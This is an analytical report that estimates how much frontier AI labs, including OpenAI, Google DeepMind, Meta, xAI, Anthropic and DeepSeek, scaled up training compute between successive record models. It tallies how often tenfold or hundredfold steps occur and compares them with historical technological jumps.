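Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, thought the pause would be temporary, writing that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Arithmetic supports his view. Tripling post-training compute adds only 2% to the total when post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, but doubles the total when the two are equal, so post-training is then no longer a low-compute alternative to scaling pretraining. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining to parity in eight months.

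OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August 2022 and probably started training GPT-4.5 in May 2024, 21 months later. It finished its next known large base model about a year and a half after the GPT-4.5 run ended.

### Spud and Astra

OpenAI had finished pretraining that base model, code-named Spud, by late March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, which relied on a report in The Information. OpenAI decided to shut down its video app, Sora, to free up compute for Spud and other priorities. In remarks quoted on the podcast CoRecursive, Brockman called the model "a new base, a new pre-train" and said it drew on about two years of research.

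Spud probably became GPT-5.5, judging by the timing. OpenAI said in April that it had trained GPT-5.5 at its Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, on Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to CalcSnippets' *OpenAI's 10GW Compute Push Is the Kind of Infrastructure Story*. Spud's training compute is not public, so it may or may not have been a record run. If it used 4.5e26 FLOP, for example, OpenAI made two roughly twofold steps in 2026, and the 4.3-fold step in the table is the product of both.

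Astra was definitely a record. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining for the first time, at the Stargate site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also put the number at slightly over 100,000 and said the hardware was Grace Blackwell systems. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) once calls these 100,000 server racks, but this must be a mistake, because each rack holds 72 GPUs and the total would be over seven million.

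OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture, parameter count or training time. The estimate of 9.4e26 FLOP that Our World in Data reports from Epoch's database has no error band, but it fits the hardware. A Blackwell GPU of this kind peaks at about 2.5e15 16-bit operations a second. At 33% utilization, the same as for GPT-4, 100,000 of them would take 132 days to reach that total. A run of a little over four months is plausible for a model that came out in September and, according to Artificial Analysis, has training data up to April.

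If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic for a run of that length, Astra's total would be nearer 1.9e27. A longer run or a cluster well above 100,000 GPUs would also raise it. Epoch probably started from the same GPU count, so the agreement is weak evidence that its other assumptions are right.

Faster chips account for most of the increase in training compute from GPT-4.5 to Astra. OpenAI used about 1.6 times as many GPUs, and each was 2.5 times as fast. That leaves a factor of only 1.1 for longer training or better utilization.

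### Threefold growth a year since GPT-4

Astra used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier. Based on the hardware figures above, the number of chips grew fourfold over that period, chip speed grew eightfold, and longer training contributed a factor of about 1.4. Compute grew threefold a year on average.

This is well below the fivefold annual growth that Epoch estimates for frontier language models as a group. At fivefold a year from GPT-4, OpenAI would have reached 5.6e27 FLOP by September 2026, six times Astra's estimated compute. Even at fourfold, the low end of Epoch's interval, it would have reached 2.6e27 FLOP. GPT-4's compute was close to the industry trend for its date, so it wasn't an unusually high starting point.

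Errors in the two compute figures probably don't explain the whole gap. If each figure is accurate within a factor of 3, compute grew between 1.9-fold and 4.7-fold a year. The gap could disappear if Astra's figure is much too low. If that figure could be off by a factor of 10, the top of the range would rise to about 6-fold a year.

The growth rate also seems to have fallen with each step, from 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to 3.3-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and then to 2.6-fold between GPT-4.5 and Astra. The last two rates are too uncertain to rank because both depend on GPT-4.5's compute. If GPT-4.5 used 1.5e26 FLOP instead of 2.2e26, the rate rose from 2.7-fold a year before GPT-4.5 to 3.4-fold after it.

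OpenAI still holds the record despite slower growth, because Astra is the largest run with a public estimate. Astra also arrived slightly ahead of at least one informed forecast. You's 2025 forecast was that no pretraining run would reach 1e27 FLOP until 2027. Astra came within 6% of that total in September 2026, although its figure may include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

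## How much did Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek scale up?

The best estimates suggest that OpenAI's main competitors have mostly increased the training compute of their language models by less than about twelvefold at a time. Meta increased its training compute 45-fold in a year, but in two steps, and xAI made two steps of about tenfold within 16 months. DeepMind made a jump of around a hundredfold in 2016 and 2017, but with a program that played Go.

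The tables below follow the same conventions as those for OpenAI, and the error bands are again judgements. Even the narrowest band, 3×, is too wide for models whose developers published parameter and token counts, such as Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

### AlphaGo Zero

| Model and date | Training compute in FLOP (error band) | Scale-up ratio | 90% range for the ratio | Months since last record | Excess growth in years |
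|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 1.9e21 (10×) | | | | |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 1.5e23 (10×) | 79 | 3 to 2,100 | 10 | +1.9 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 3.4e23 (3×) | 2.3 | 1 to 29 | 9 | −0.3 |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero, published 19 months later, used about 180 times as much compute. OpenAI's 2018 estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute was about half as high, which would make the increase about 85-fold.

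The extra compute went into generating games. AlphaGo Lee learned partly from records of human play, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, with a long search before every move. DeepMind reported that its largest version played 29 million games. At around 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulated positions a move, that makes 9.3e12 positions. The neural network had about 80 layers, each with 590,000 weights that it applied at all 361 points of the board, so evaluating one position took about 3.4e10 operations. Multiplying the two gives 3.2e23 FLOP, close to the figure in the table.

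AlphaGo Zero used slightly more compute than GPT-3 did in 2020. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its main trend for frontier models because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which is unusual. Frontier compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 without the two models, but only 3.3-fold with them, because including them makes the starting point much higher.

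DeepMind then went four years without a larger training run. Gopher, the language model it published in December 2021, used only 1.9 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

### Google and the merger

| Model and release date | Training compute in FLOP (error band) | Scale-up ratio | 90% range for the ratio | Months since last record | Excess growth in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 6.3e23 (3×) | | | | |
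| PaLM, April 2022 | 2.5e24 (3×) | 4.0 | 1 to 19 | 4 | +0.5 |
| PaLM 2, May 2023 | 7.3e24 (10×) | 2.9 | 1 to 37 | 13 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 5.0e25 (10×) | 6.8 | 1 to 180 | 7 | +0.6 |

Google owned two AI labs until April 2023, when it merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. Gopher came from DeepMind, and PaLM came from the rest of Google. The table counts the two labs as one throughout, as Epoch does when it estimates Google DeepMind's growth since 2012.

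How the merger is treated matters most for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the first large model from the combined lab. It used about seven times as much compute as PaLM 2, but 79 times as much as Gopher, which is the previous record if Google DeepMind counts as a continuation of DeepMind alone. Treating Google and DeepMind as one lab is more sensible, because the merged lab inherited Google Brain's people and experience, and DeepMind had already been using Google's chips. The choice hardly affects excess growth, which is +0.7 years for the 79-fold jump, because that jump took 24 months, and +0.6 years for the sevenfold one.

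PaLM's step is uncertain for a different reason. Google had held the industry record since September 2021, when it published FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters and a training set of 2.49 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, training on the whole set once would take 2.0e24 FLOP, so PaLM would barely have set a record. But Google reported only 3.6e23 FLOP for LaMDA, a chatbot model built on the same kind of base. FLAN's base model was probably trained on only a fraction of the set, so the table omits FLAN.

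The Gemini 1.0 Ultra figure combines benchmark scores with guesses about hardware. *Compute-intensive models*, a copy of Epoch's database from early 2025, lists 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips for the run. Each chip peaks at 2.75e14 operations a second, so at 40% utilization they would take 92 days to reach 5e25 FLOP, a normal length for a large run. Other outside estimates go as high as 9e25, which would make the step from PaLM 2 about twelvefold. Epoch tested whether the model marked an acceleration at Google and found no decisive evidence of one.

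Little is known about the training compute of Google's later models. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, used 1.6e25 FLOP, a third of Gemini Ultra's total. Epoch gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because algorithms had improved by then, so an estimate based on benchmark scores would be too high. It gives none for Gemini 2.5 Pro because that model does extra computation when answering, which raises its scores without extra training.

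A commenter in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that Google sized Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute. That would be 2.1e26 to 5.3e26 FLOP, or 4 to 11 times the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 23 months earlier. Even the top of that range would be slower growth than the industry trend. The commenter makes the same guess for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which now looks likely to have used less than 1e26 FLOP. The Gemini figure could be too high as well.

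### Meta's two steps in a year

| Model and release date | Training compute in FLOP (error band) | Scale-up ratio | 90% range for the ratio | Months since last record | Excess growth in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B, February 2023 | 5.5e23 (3×) | | | | |
| Llama 2-70B, July 2023 | 8.4e23 (3×) | 1.5 | 1 to 7 | 5 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3-70B, April 2024 | 6.3e24 (3×) | 7.5 | 2 to 35 | 9 | +0.5 |
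| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 3.8e25 (3×) | 6.0 | 1 to 28 | 3 | +0.9 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, April 2025 (preview) | 5.2e25 (3×) | 1.4 | 1 to 6 | 8 | −0.5 |

Meta published the parameter and training token counts for its Llama models, so its 45-fold increase in training compute from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 is the best documented large increase at any lab. Parameters rose 5.8-fold, from 70 billion to 405 billion, and training tokens rose 7.8-fold, from 2 trillion to 15.6 trillion. OpenAI's increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3, by contrast, came almost entirely from a larger model.

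Meta trained the 405B model on 16,384 H100s, according to *Compute-intensive models*. At 40% utilization, the run would have taken 68 days, or about 27 million chip-hours. Llama 2-70B took 1.72 million chip-hours on older A100s, so the 405B model used roughly 16 times as many chip-hours, on chips about three times as fast.

This can be counted as one jump or two, depending on how one treats Llama 3-70B, which came out three months before the 405B model and was itself a record for Meta. Both belong to the same generation, and Meta was already working on the larger one when it released the smaller. The 45x figure shows how much Meta's ambitions changed between generations, while 7.5x and 6.0x measure how far each run exceeded anything Meta had released before. The total excess growth is about 1.4 years either way.

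The increase was partly catching up. Llama 2 used a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's compute, while Llama 3.1-405B used nearly twice as much as GPT-4 and three quarters as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Meta scaled up more slowly after it reached the frontier. Epoch's figure for Llama 4 Behemoth is preliminary because Meta announced the model while it was still training, and Meta didn't release it afterward. Without that figure, Llama 3.1-405B would be the last Meta record with a compute figure.

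There are no public compute figures for Meta's newer Muse models. In data from late November 2026, Our World in Data found a Meta model among the seven largest compute estimates, but that model could be Behemoth or even Llama 3.1-405B. A Muse model with ten times Behemoth's compute would have used 5.2e26 FLOP, about as much as the largest known training run before Astra.

### How xAI caught up

| Model and release date | Training compute in FLOP (error band) | Scale-up ratio | 90% range for the ratio | Months since last record | Excess growth in years |
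|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1, November 2023 | 2.9e24 (10×) | | | | |
| Grok-2, August 2024 | 3.0e25 (3×) | 10 | 1 to 130 | 9 | +0.7 |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 3.5e26 (3×) | 12 | 3 to 56 | 6 | +1.0 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5e26 (10×) | 1.4 | 1 to 18 | 5 | −0.2 |

Grok 3 was the first model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released the model less than two years after Elon Musk founded the company.

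The step to Grok 3 was the largest of the three. Epoch's older, higher figure of 4.6e26 FLOP would make it nearly 16-fold. xAI said that it trained Grok 3 with around 15 times the compute of Grok-2, and that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s running for three months would do about 3.1e26 FLOP, which is closer to the lower figure. That figure can still be consistent with a 15-fold step, because Grok-2 would then have used 2.3e25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4. So the step was probably between 12- and 16-fold, a much narrower range than the table's, although both ends depend on what xAI has said.

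Epoch labels the estimates for both models "confident", which seems generous. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reserves "confident" for estimates based on specific technical details from a reliable source, and uses "likely" when the source is trustworthy but vague.

xAI's compute grew 120-fold between Grok-1 and Grok 3, or about 41-fold a year. The fivefold industry trend would have produced only an eightfold increase in the same 15 months.

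A newcomer can grow this fast because it starts behind. If a lab begins a factor of *D* below the frontier and catches up in *T* years, while the frontier grows by a factor *g* each year, the lab's own yearly growth has to be:

newcomer's growth = *g* × *D*^(1/*T*)

When xAI released Grok-1, GPT-4 had the largest known training compute, about seven times as much as Grok-1. To close a sevenfold gap in 1.3 years while the frontier grows fivefold a year, a lab must increase its training compute about 23-fold a year. xAI scaled up even faster because it went well past the other labs.

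The extra factor disappears when *D* reaches one, leaving only *g*. Until then, the newcomer can buy existing chips and use training methods that others have already tried at that scale. At the frontier, it has to wait for larger data centres like other labs. Meta followed the same course, with a 45-fold increase up to the frontier and then a 1.4-fold step. Training compute for language models as a whole also grew more slowly once they caught up with the rest of AI around 2020.

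xAI's growth also slowed with Grok 4, at least in total compute. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo reports that the company used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. xAI indicated at the launch that it had kept pretraining at the same scale. If *P* is the pretraining compute and *r* is Grok 3's reinforcement learning compute, then:

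*P* + *r* = 3.5e26 and *P* + 10*r* = 5e26

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 9*r* = 1.5e26, so *r* is about 1.7e25 and *P* about 3.3e26. Reinforcement learning went from 5% of total training compute for Grok 3 to a third for Grok 4. The tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore raised the total only 1.4-fold.

The increase was larger when measured in chip time. Much of reinforcement learning is spent generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does. In an analysis of research and training compute, Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints, an hour of reinforcement learning produces half as many operations, so Grok 4's two stages would have taken about the same chip time. xAI may therefore have kept its cluster busy for nearly twice as long, even though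 Grok 4 looks like a small step when measured in operations.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Epoch AI warns that the Grok 4 estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 1e27 FLOP by late 2025, but calls them dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 1e26.

xAI's models since Grok 4 have no compute figures. Musk announced that a base model called V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training. If a quarter of the parameters are active for each token, as in Grok-1, matching Grok 4's total would take about 220 trillion training tokens, 14 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. V9-Medium was probably not a record run, then, and the name suggests that xAI planned a larger one.

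xAI has the hardware for a large jump. It is now part of SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 site in Tennessee is the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The previous largest had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips could do 2.2e27 FLOP in three months, more than twice Astra's total.

### Anthropic's few clues

| Model and release date | Training compute in FLOP (error band) | Scale-up ratio | 90% range for the ratio | Months since last record | Excess growth in years |
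|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 1.6e25 (10×) | | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3.6e25 (10×) | 2.2 | 1 to 57 | 4 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 1.5e26 or 7e25 (10×) | 4 or 2 | 1 to 110 | 11 | 0.0 or −0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.0, 2026 | 3e26 (10×, a guess) | 2 or 4 | 1 to 110 | unknown | unknown |

Anthropic has never published the training compute for any of these models. By the available estimates, compute grew twofold to fourfold from one model to the next, though every range in the table is wide enough to allow a tenfold increase.

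Even the first increase, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may not be real, because Epoch inferred the compute for both models from benchmark scores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $20 million to $50 million would buy 1.4e25 to 3.6e25 FLOP. The low end is slightly less than the estimate for Claude 3 Opus, so Anthropic may have trained a much better model with no more compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost about the same and probably didn't set a compute record.

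Epoch judged that Claude Opus 4 was almost certainly a larger run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It estimated 1.5e26 FLOP, with a likely range of 5e25 to 2e26, reasoning that Opus was the larger model and could have been on a similar scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The second figure in the table is Vladimir Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 line, made after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 1e26. If the lower figure is right, the step to Opus 4 was about twofold, and the larger step came later, with Mythos and Fable.

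There are only guesses for those two lines. In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov considers 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. Before the disclosure, guesses for the Mythos generation were around 1e27 FLOP. Nesov thinks Fable 5.2 is the same model with more training.

The pretraining losses that Kaplan published don't show how much compute grew, because a lower loss can also come from better data or a better training method. The clearest case is Anthropic's internal model from November 2026. 机器之心 reported that it had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and a much higher overall capability score than Fable 5.2. Nesov suspects that it isn't a larger model. He thinks it benefits from new pretraining methods, which he estimates help about as much as tripling the compute.

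The next increase in size would come with a pretraining run that Anthropic has voluntarily delayed until January 2027. Nesov guesses that this run would use 1.5e27 FLOP, five times his figure for Fable 5.0.

A lack of money doesn't explain the modest steps, because Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

### DeepSeek's small steps

| Model and release date | Training compute in FLOP (error band) | Scale-up ratio | 90% range for the ratio | Months since last record | Excess growth in years |
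|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B, November 2023 | 8.0e23 (3×) | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 1.0e24 (3×) | 1.3 | 1 to 6 | 5 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3e24 (3×) | 3.2 | 1 to 15 | 8 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 9.4e24 (3×) | 2.9 | 1 to 13 | 16 | −0.7 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek also started far below the frontier, but it has not moved closer. DeepSeek-V2 used a fiftieth as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest known model at the time, and V4-Pro used about a hundredth as much as Astra. DeepSeek's compute grew about threefold a year between V2 and V4, roughly as fast as OpenAI's has grown since GPT-4, but from a much lower base.

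DeepSeek publishes enough to make these figures fairly reliable. It trained V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3e24 FLOP by the six-operations rule. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, which matches the FLOP estimate if the chips ran at 33% of their 16-bit peak. The run used 2,048 chips and took less than two months. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek reported 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion tokens. The step from V3 to V4-Pro was only slightly smaller than DeepSeek's largest, which was the step to V3.

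R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, isn't in the table because DeepSeek made it by training V3 further, and Epoch counts the two as one model. Most of the improvement people noticed from DeepSeek therefore came without a new pretraining run.

DeepSeek's models also performed better for their training compute than their peers. Epoch estimates that V2 scored as well as a typical model trained with 4.6 times as much compute. Ho and colleagues found that efficiency across the field improved 2.8-fold a year. If DeepSeek's efficiency improved at that rate after V2, its ninefold increase in raw compute between V2 and V4 amounted to about a 70-fold increase in effective compute.

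DeepSeek may have had little choice, because a lab needs chips to use the newcomer's advantage and US export controls limit which ones Chinese companies can buy. Domestic alternatives are still on a smaller scale. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

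## How often does a lab scale up tenfold or a hundredfold in one step?

Roughly one in four training runs that set a new compute record for a lab used at least ten times the compute of that lab's previous record. Hundredfold steps are much rarer: GPT-3 is the only clear example among language models, and no lab has made one since. No published count of these steps appears to exist, so the tally below is original. Its sample is small.

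### Five tenfold steps in 22

The lab-by-lab tables above contain 22 steps between language models at six labs (OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek). The time from each lab's first listed model to its last adds up to about 19 lab-years.

| Size of step | Number of steps | Share of steps | Lab-years per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3x | 14 | 64% | 1.4 |
| At least 10x | 5 | 23% | 4 |
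| At least 30x | 1 or 2 | 5% or 9% | 19 or 10 |
| At least 100x | 1 or 2 | 5% or 9% | 19 or 10 |

The five tenfold steps led to GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4.5, Grok-2 and Grok 3. The last two rows depend on which of the two figures for GPT-1's compute is right, because the step to GPT-2 is 23-fold with one figure and roughly a hundredfold with the other.

The rate per lab-year is probably a little too high, because it counts time only up to each lab's last listed record. If no lab has made another tenfold step since then, the same five steps are spread over about 26 lab-years up to December 2026, or about one every five lab-years. But Our World in Data notes that many of the newest leading models have no compute figure, so some recent steps may be missing.

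Chance also matters in a sample this small. If the steps were independent, five tenfold steps in 22 would be consistent with a true share of 12% to 40% (a 90% interval), and a single hundredfold step in 22 with a true share of 1% to 18%.

The steps to GPT-4.5 and Grok-2 were only just above tenfold, so a small error in either estimate could remove that step from the count. OpenAI also probably made one more tenfold step than the table shows. GPT-4 used 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, and the usual estimate for GPT-3.5 splits this increase into two steps of about eightfold, but that estimate is only good to within a factor of 10. If GPT-3.5 used more than 3.1e24 FLOP, the first step was at least tenfold, and if it used less than 2.1e24, the second was. There is about a one in eight chance that the true figure lies between those values, which would make both steps smaller than tenfold.

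### How the count changes with the rules

The main count treats every language model that set a record for its lab as a separate step. It would also be reasonable to count one step per generation, which merges GPT-3.5 into the step to GPT-4 and treats Meta's two Llama 3 models as one. Another reasonable rule is to count every kind of AI system, including those that play games.

| Rule | Steps | At least 3x | At least 10x | At least 30x | At least 100x |
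|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every record language model | 22 | 14 (64%) | 5 (23%) | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| One step per generation | 20 | 12 (60%) | 7 (35%) | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| All AI systems | 26 | 16 (62%) | 6 (23%) | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

The share of tenfold steps is fairly stable, but the number of larger steps depends on which models are counted. Counting by generation produces a 67-fold step up to GPT-4 and a 45-fold step up to Llama 3.1-405B, and both disappear if the models in between are counted separately.

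Including game-playing systems removes the one clear hundredfold step, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, because OpenAI Five came between them and splits the increase into steps of about 35-fold and fivefold. It also adds three DeepMind steps, one of 79-fold to AlphaGo Master and two of about twofold, to AlphaGo Zero and to Gopher. With these systems included, there has been at most one hundredfold step, and only if GPT-1's training compute was at the low end of its range.

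Counting only pretraining compute changes the result less. Grok 4 no longer counts as a tenfold step, because xAI kept pretraining at about the same scale as for Grok 3. That leaves five tenfold steps out of 21. The step to GPT-6 Astra could also shrink. If reinforcement learning made up more than about 30% of Astra's total compute, its pretraining used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.5's.

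Unreleased models have little effect on the count so far, mostly because their compute is unknown. Llama 4 Behemoth is the only one in the sample, and leaving it out removes a 1.4-fold step. Adding an unreleased model between two known records would usually make large steps rarer, but it could split a step of a hundredfold or more into two steps of tenfold or more.

The estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is disputed, but using the lower figure in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list still gives five steps of at least tenfold. GPT-4.5 becomes only a threefold step, while Astra becomes a 15-fold one.

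The choice of labs also affects this share, because these six include some of the most ambitious spenders. The same list has successive models from two smaller developers. France's Mistral roughly doubled its compute from Mistral Large to Mistral Large 2, and China's Zhipu AI tripled its from GLM-4 to GLM-4-Plus. Adding these two steps would lower the tenfold share to 21%.

The count covers only record runs, so it doesn't show how often the next flagship model is larger than the last. For example, it excludes GPT-5, which was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5.

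### Large steps mostly happened below the frontier

Both language-model steps before 2021 were at least 20-fold. Of the 20 steps since then, three were tenfold or more, and the largest, to Grok 3, was probably between 12- and 16-fold. If the five steps of tenfold or more were distributed randomly among all 22, there would be only a 4% chance that they included both of the first two. Steps this large have therefore probably become less common, although the evidence from before 2021 is only two steps by one lab.

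Newcomers have made large steps more often than established labs, but only because of xAI. xAI and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, have made six steps between them. Two were tenfold, and xAI made both. DeepSeek's largest step was 3.2-fold. The other four labs made one tenfold step out of 14 after 2020, with GPT-4.5.

A lab's distance from the frontier explains the pattern better than the lab's age. GPT-2 used less than a hundredth of the compute that DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero, and GPT-3 used about as much as AlphaGo Zero. Grok-2 used less compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. GPT-4.5 came out just after Grok 3 and used less compute according to the best estimates, though OpenAI probably finished training it first. Of the five tenfold steps, only Grok 3's took a lab well past the largest training run that anyone else had published.

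AlphaGo Master is a real exception. According to Epoch AI, it and AlphaGo Zero used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model from any lab. Nobody published another model on a similar scale until 2020, when Google released its chatbot Meena. So a lab can raise the frontier more than tenfold in one step, but the last clear case was in 2017.

### Have steps shrunk as runs became more expensive?

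*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the energy and hardware costs of frontier training runs, counting only the value that chips lost during each run as its hardware cost. By this measure, costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, and GPT-4's final run cost $40 million. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

If higher costs were steadily shrinking the steps, labs should take smaller steps when they start from a larger model. The table groups the 22 steps by the compute of the earlier model. The typical step is a geometric mean, so that one huge ratio doesn't dominate the average.

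| Compute of the earlier model | Steps | Typical step | At least 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1e22 FLOP | 2 | 62x or 130x | 2 |
| 1e23 to 1e24 | 5 | 3.4x | 0 |
| 1e24 to 1e25 | 7 | 5.1x | 1 |
| Above 1e25 | 8 | 3.4x | 2 |

Step size drops sharply once as starting compute increases, then shows no clear trend. Steps starting above 1e25 FLOP were about as large as those starting between 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP, even though the runs were far more expensive. Two of the largest recent steps, to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, started from some of the largest models.

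Game-playing systems show the same break. DeepMind's 79-fold step to AlphaGo Master and OpenAI's 35-fold step to OpenAI Five both started from about 1.9e21 FLOP. The step from OpenAI Five to GPT-3 started from 6.7e22 FLOP and was 4.7-fold, which is typical of later steps. So every step above about 16-fold started from a small model, unless one treats the models within a generation as a single model.

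Epoch AI offers a possible explanation, though it isn't confident in it. Before about 2018, developers ran experiments that used much less compute than they could have, so there was a lot of room to grow. Going beyond about 1e22 FLOP then required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. The sizes of the labs' steps fit this account well.

Cost could still rule out the largest steps without affecting ordinary ones. At unchanged chip prices, a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4 would cost $4 billion by Cottier and colleagues' measure. They also estimated that the chips and other hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, so finishing the larger run in the same time would take $80 billion of hardware. A lab that waited for better chips would pay less.

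### Separating fast steps from long gaps

A large ratio may simply mean that a lab waited a long time between models. The excess growth figures in the table correct for this, assuming an ordinary growth rate of fivefold a year.

| Step | Scale-up ratio | Years of ordinary growth | Years elapsed | Excess growth in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 165 | 3.2 | 1.3 | +1.9 |
| Llama 2-70B to Llama 3.1-405B | 45 | 2.4 | 1.0 | +1.4 |
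| Grok-2 to Grok 3 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 67 | 2.6 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.5 |

GPT-3's 165-fold increase in training compute equals 3.2 years of growth at fivefold a year (ln 165 / ln 5 = 5.11 / 1.61), but OpenAI made the jump in 15 months. This was a real acceleration, which put GPT-3 about two years ahead of that trend. Training compute for language models as a group was growing about 9.5-fold a year at the time, and at that rate GPT-3 was about one year ahead.

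Meta's 45-fold increase was also a real acceleration, and it is better documented. It exceeded ordinary growth by 1.8 years' worth if compute ordinarily grows fourfold a year, or by 1.1 years' worth if it grows sixfold. The main count leaves this increase out because Llama 3-70B splits it into two steps, each less than tenfold and with less than a year's excess growth.

One way to avoid this problem is to check whether the training compute of a lab's largest model ever grew tenfold within about a year, regardless of individual steps. It did at OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but on the available estimates it did not at Google, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

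The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than Meta's but almost exactly on trend. Errors in the GPT-4 figure are unlikely to change this much. The copy of Epoch's database in *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4, so the step was between 26- and 140-fold. The excess growth is then between −0.8 and +0.3 years, so even at the top of the range OpenAI was only about three months ahead of trend.

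Counting GPT-3.5 separately hides this, because it turns one step that was on trend into a slow step and a fast one.

Of the 21 steps with known dates, four have an excess of about a year or more: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 3. Excluding GPT-4, which was on trend when measured from GPT-3, leaves three, or about one step in seven. Steps this fast are therefore rarer than tenfold steps. GPT-4.5, for example, was a tenfold step but came half a year behind trend.

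Labs also tended to slow down after a fast step. GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were each at least 0.9 years ahead of the ordinary pace, and the same lab's next record model was behind that pace each time. About half of all steps were behind, so four out of four is weak evidence. Overestimating a model's compute would also make one step look fast and the next look slow, but that can't explain the slowdown after GPT-3 or Llama 3.1, whose compute is well known.

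### What other technologies add

AI Impacts also measured jumps in years of past progress, in a study meant to show how likely abrupt progress in AI might be. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose metrics for them, such as the height of the tallest building, and collected historical records. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it.

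A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress, 39 of which were more than a hundred years. Only 14 of the 39 were robust, and they came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were robust jumps of more than a hundred years.

That percentage is the closest thing in the study to the share of large steps at AI labs, but it can't be used directly as a base rate. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. AI training compute also normally grows much faster than some of the quantities in the study. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it. Ships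 had been growing so slowly that this jump equaled around 400 years of growth at the earlier rate. AI training compute ordinarily grows fivefold in one year.

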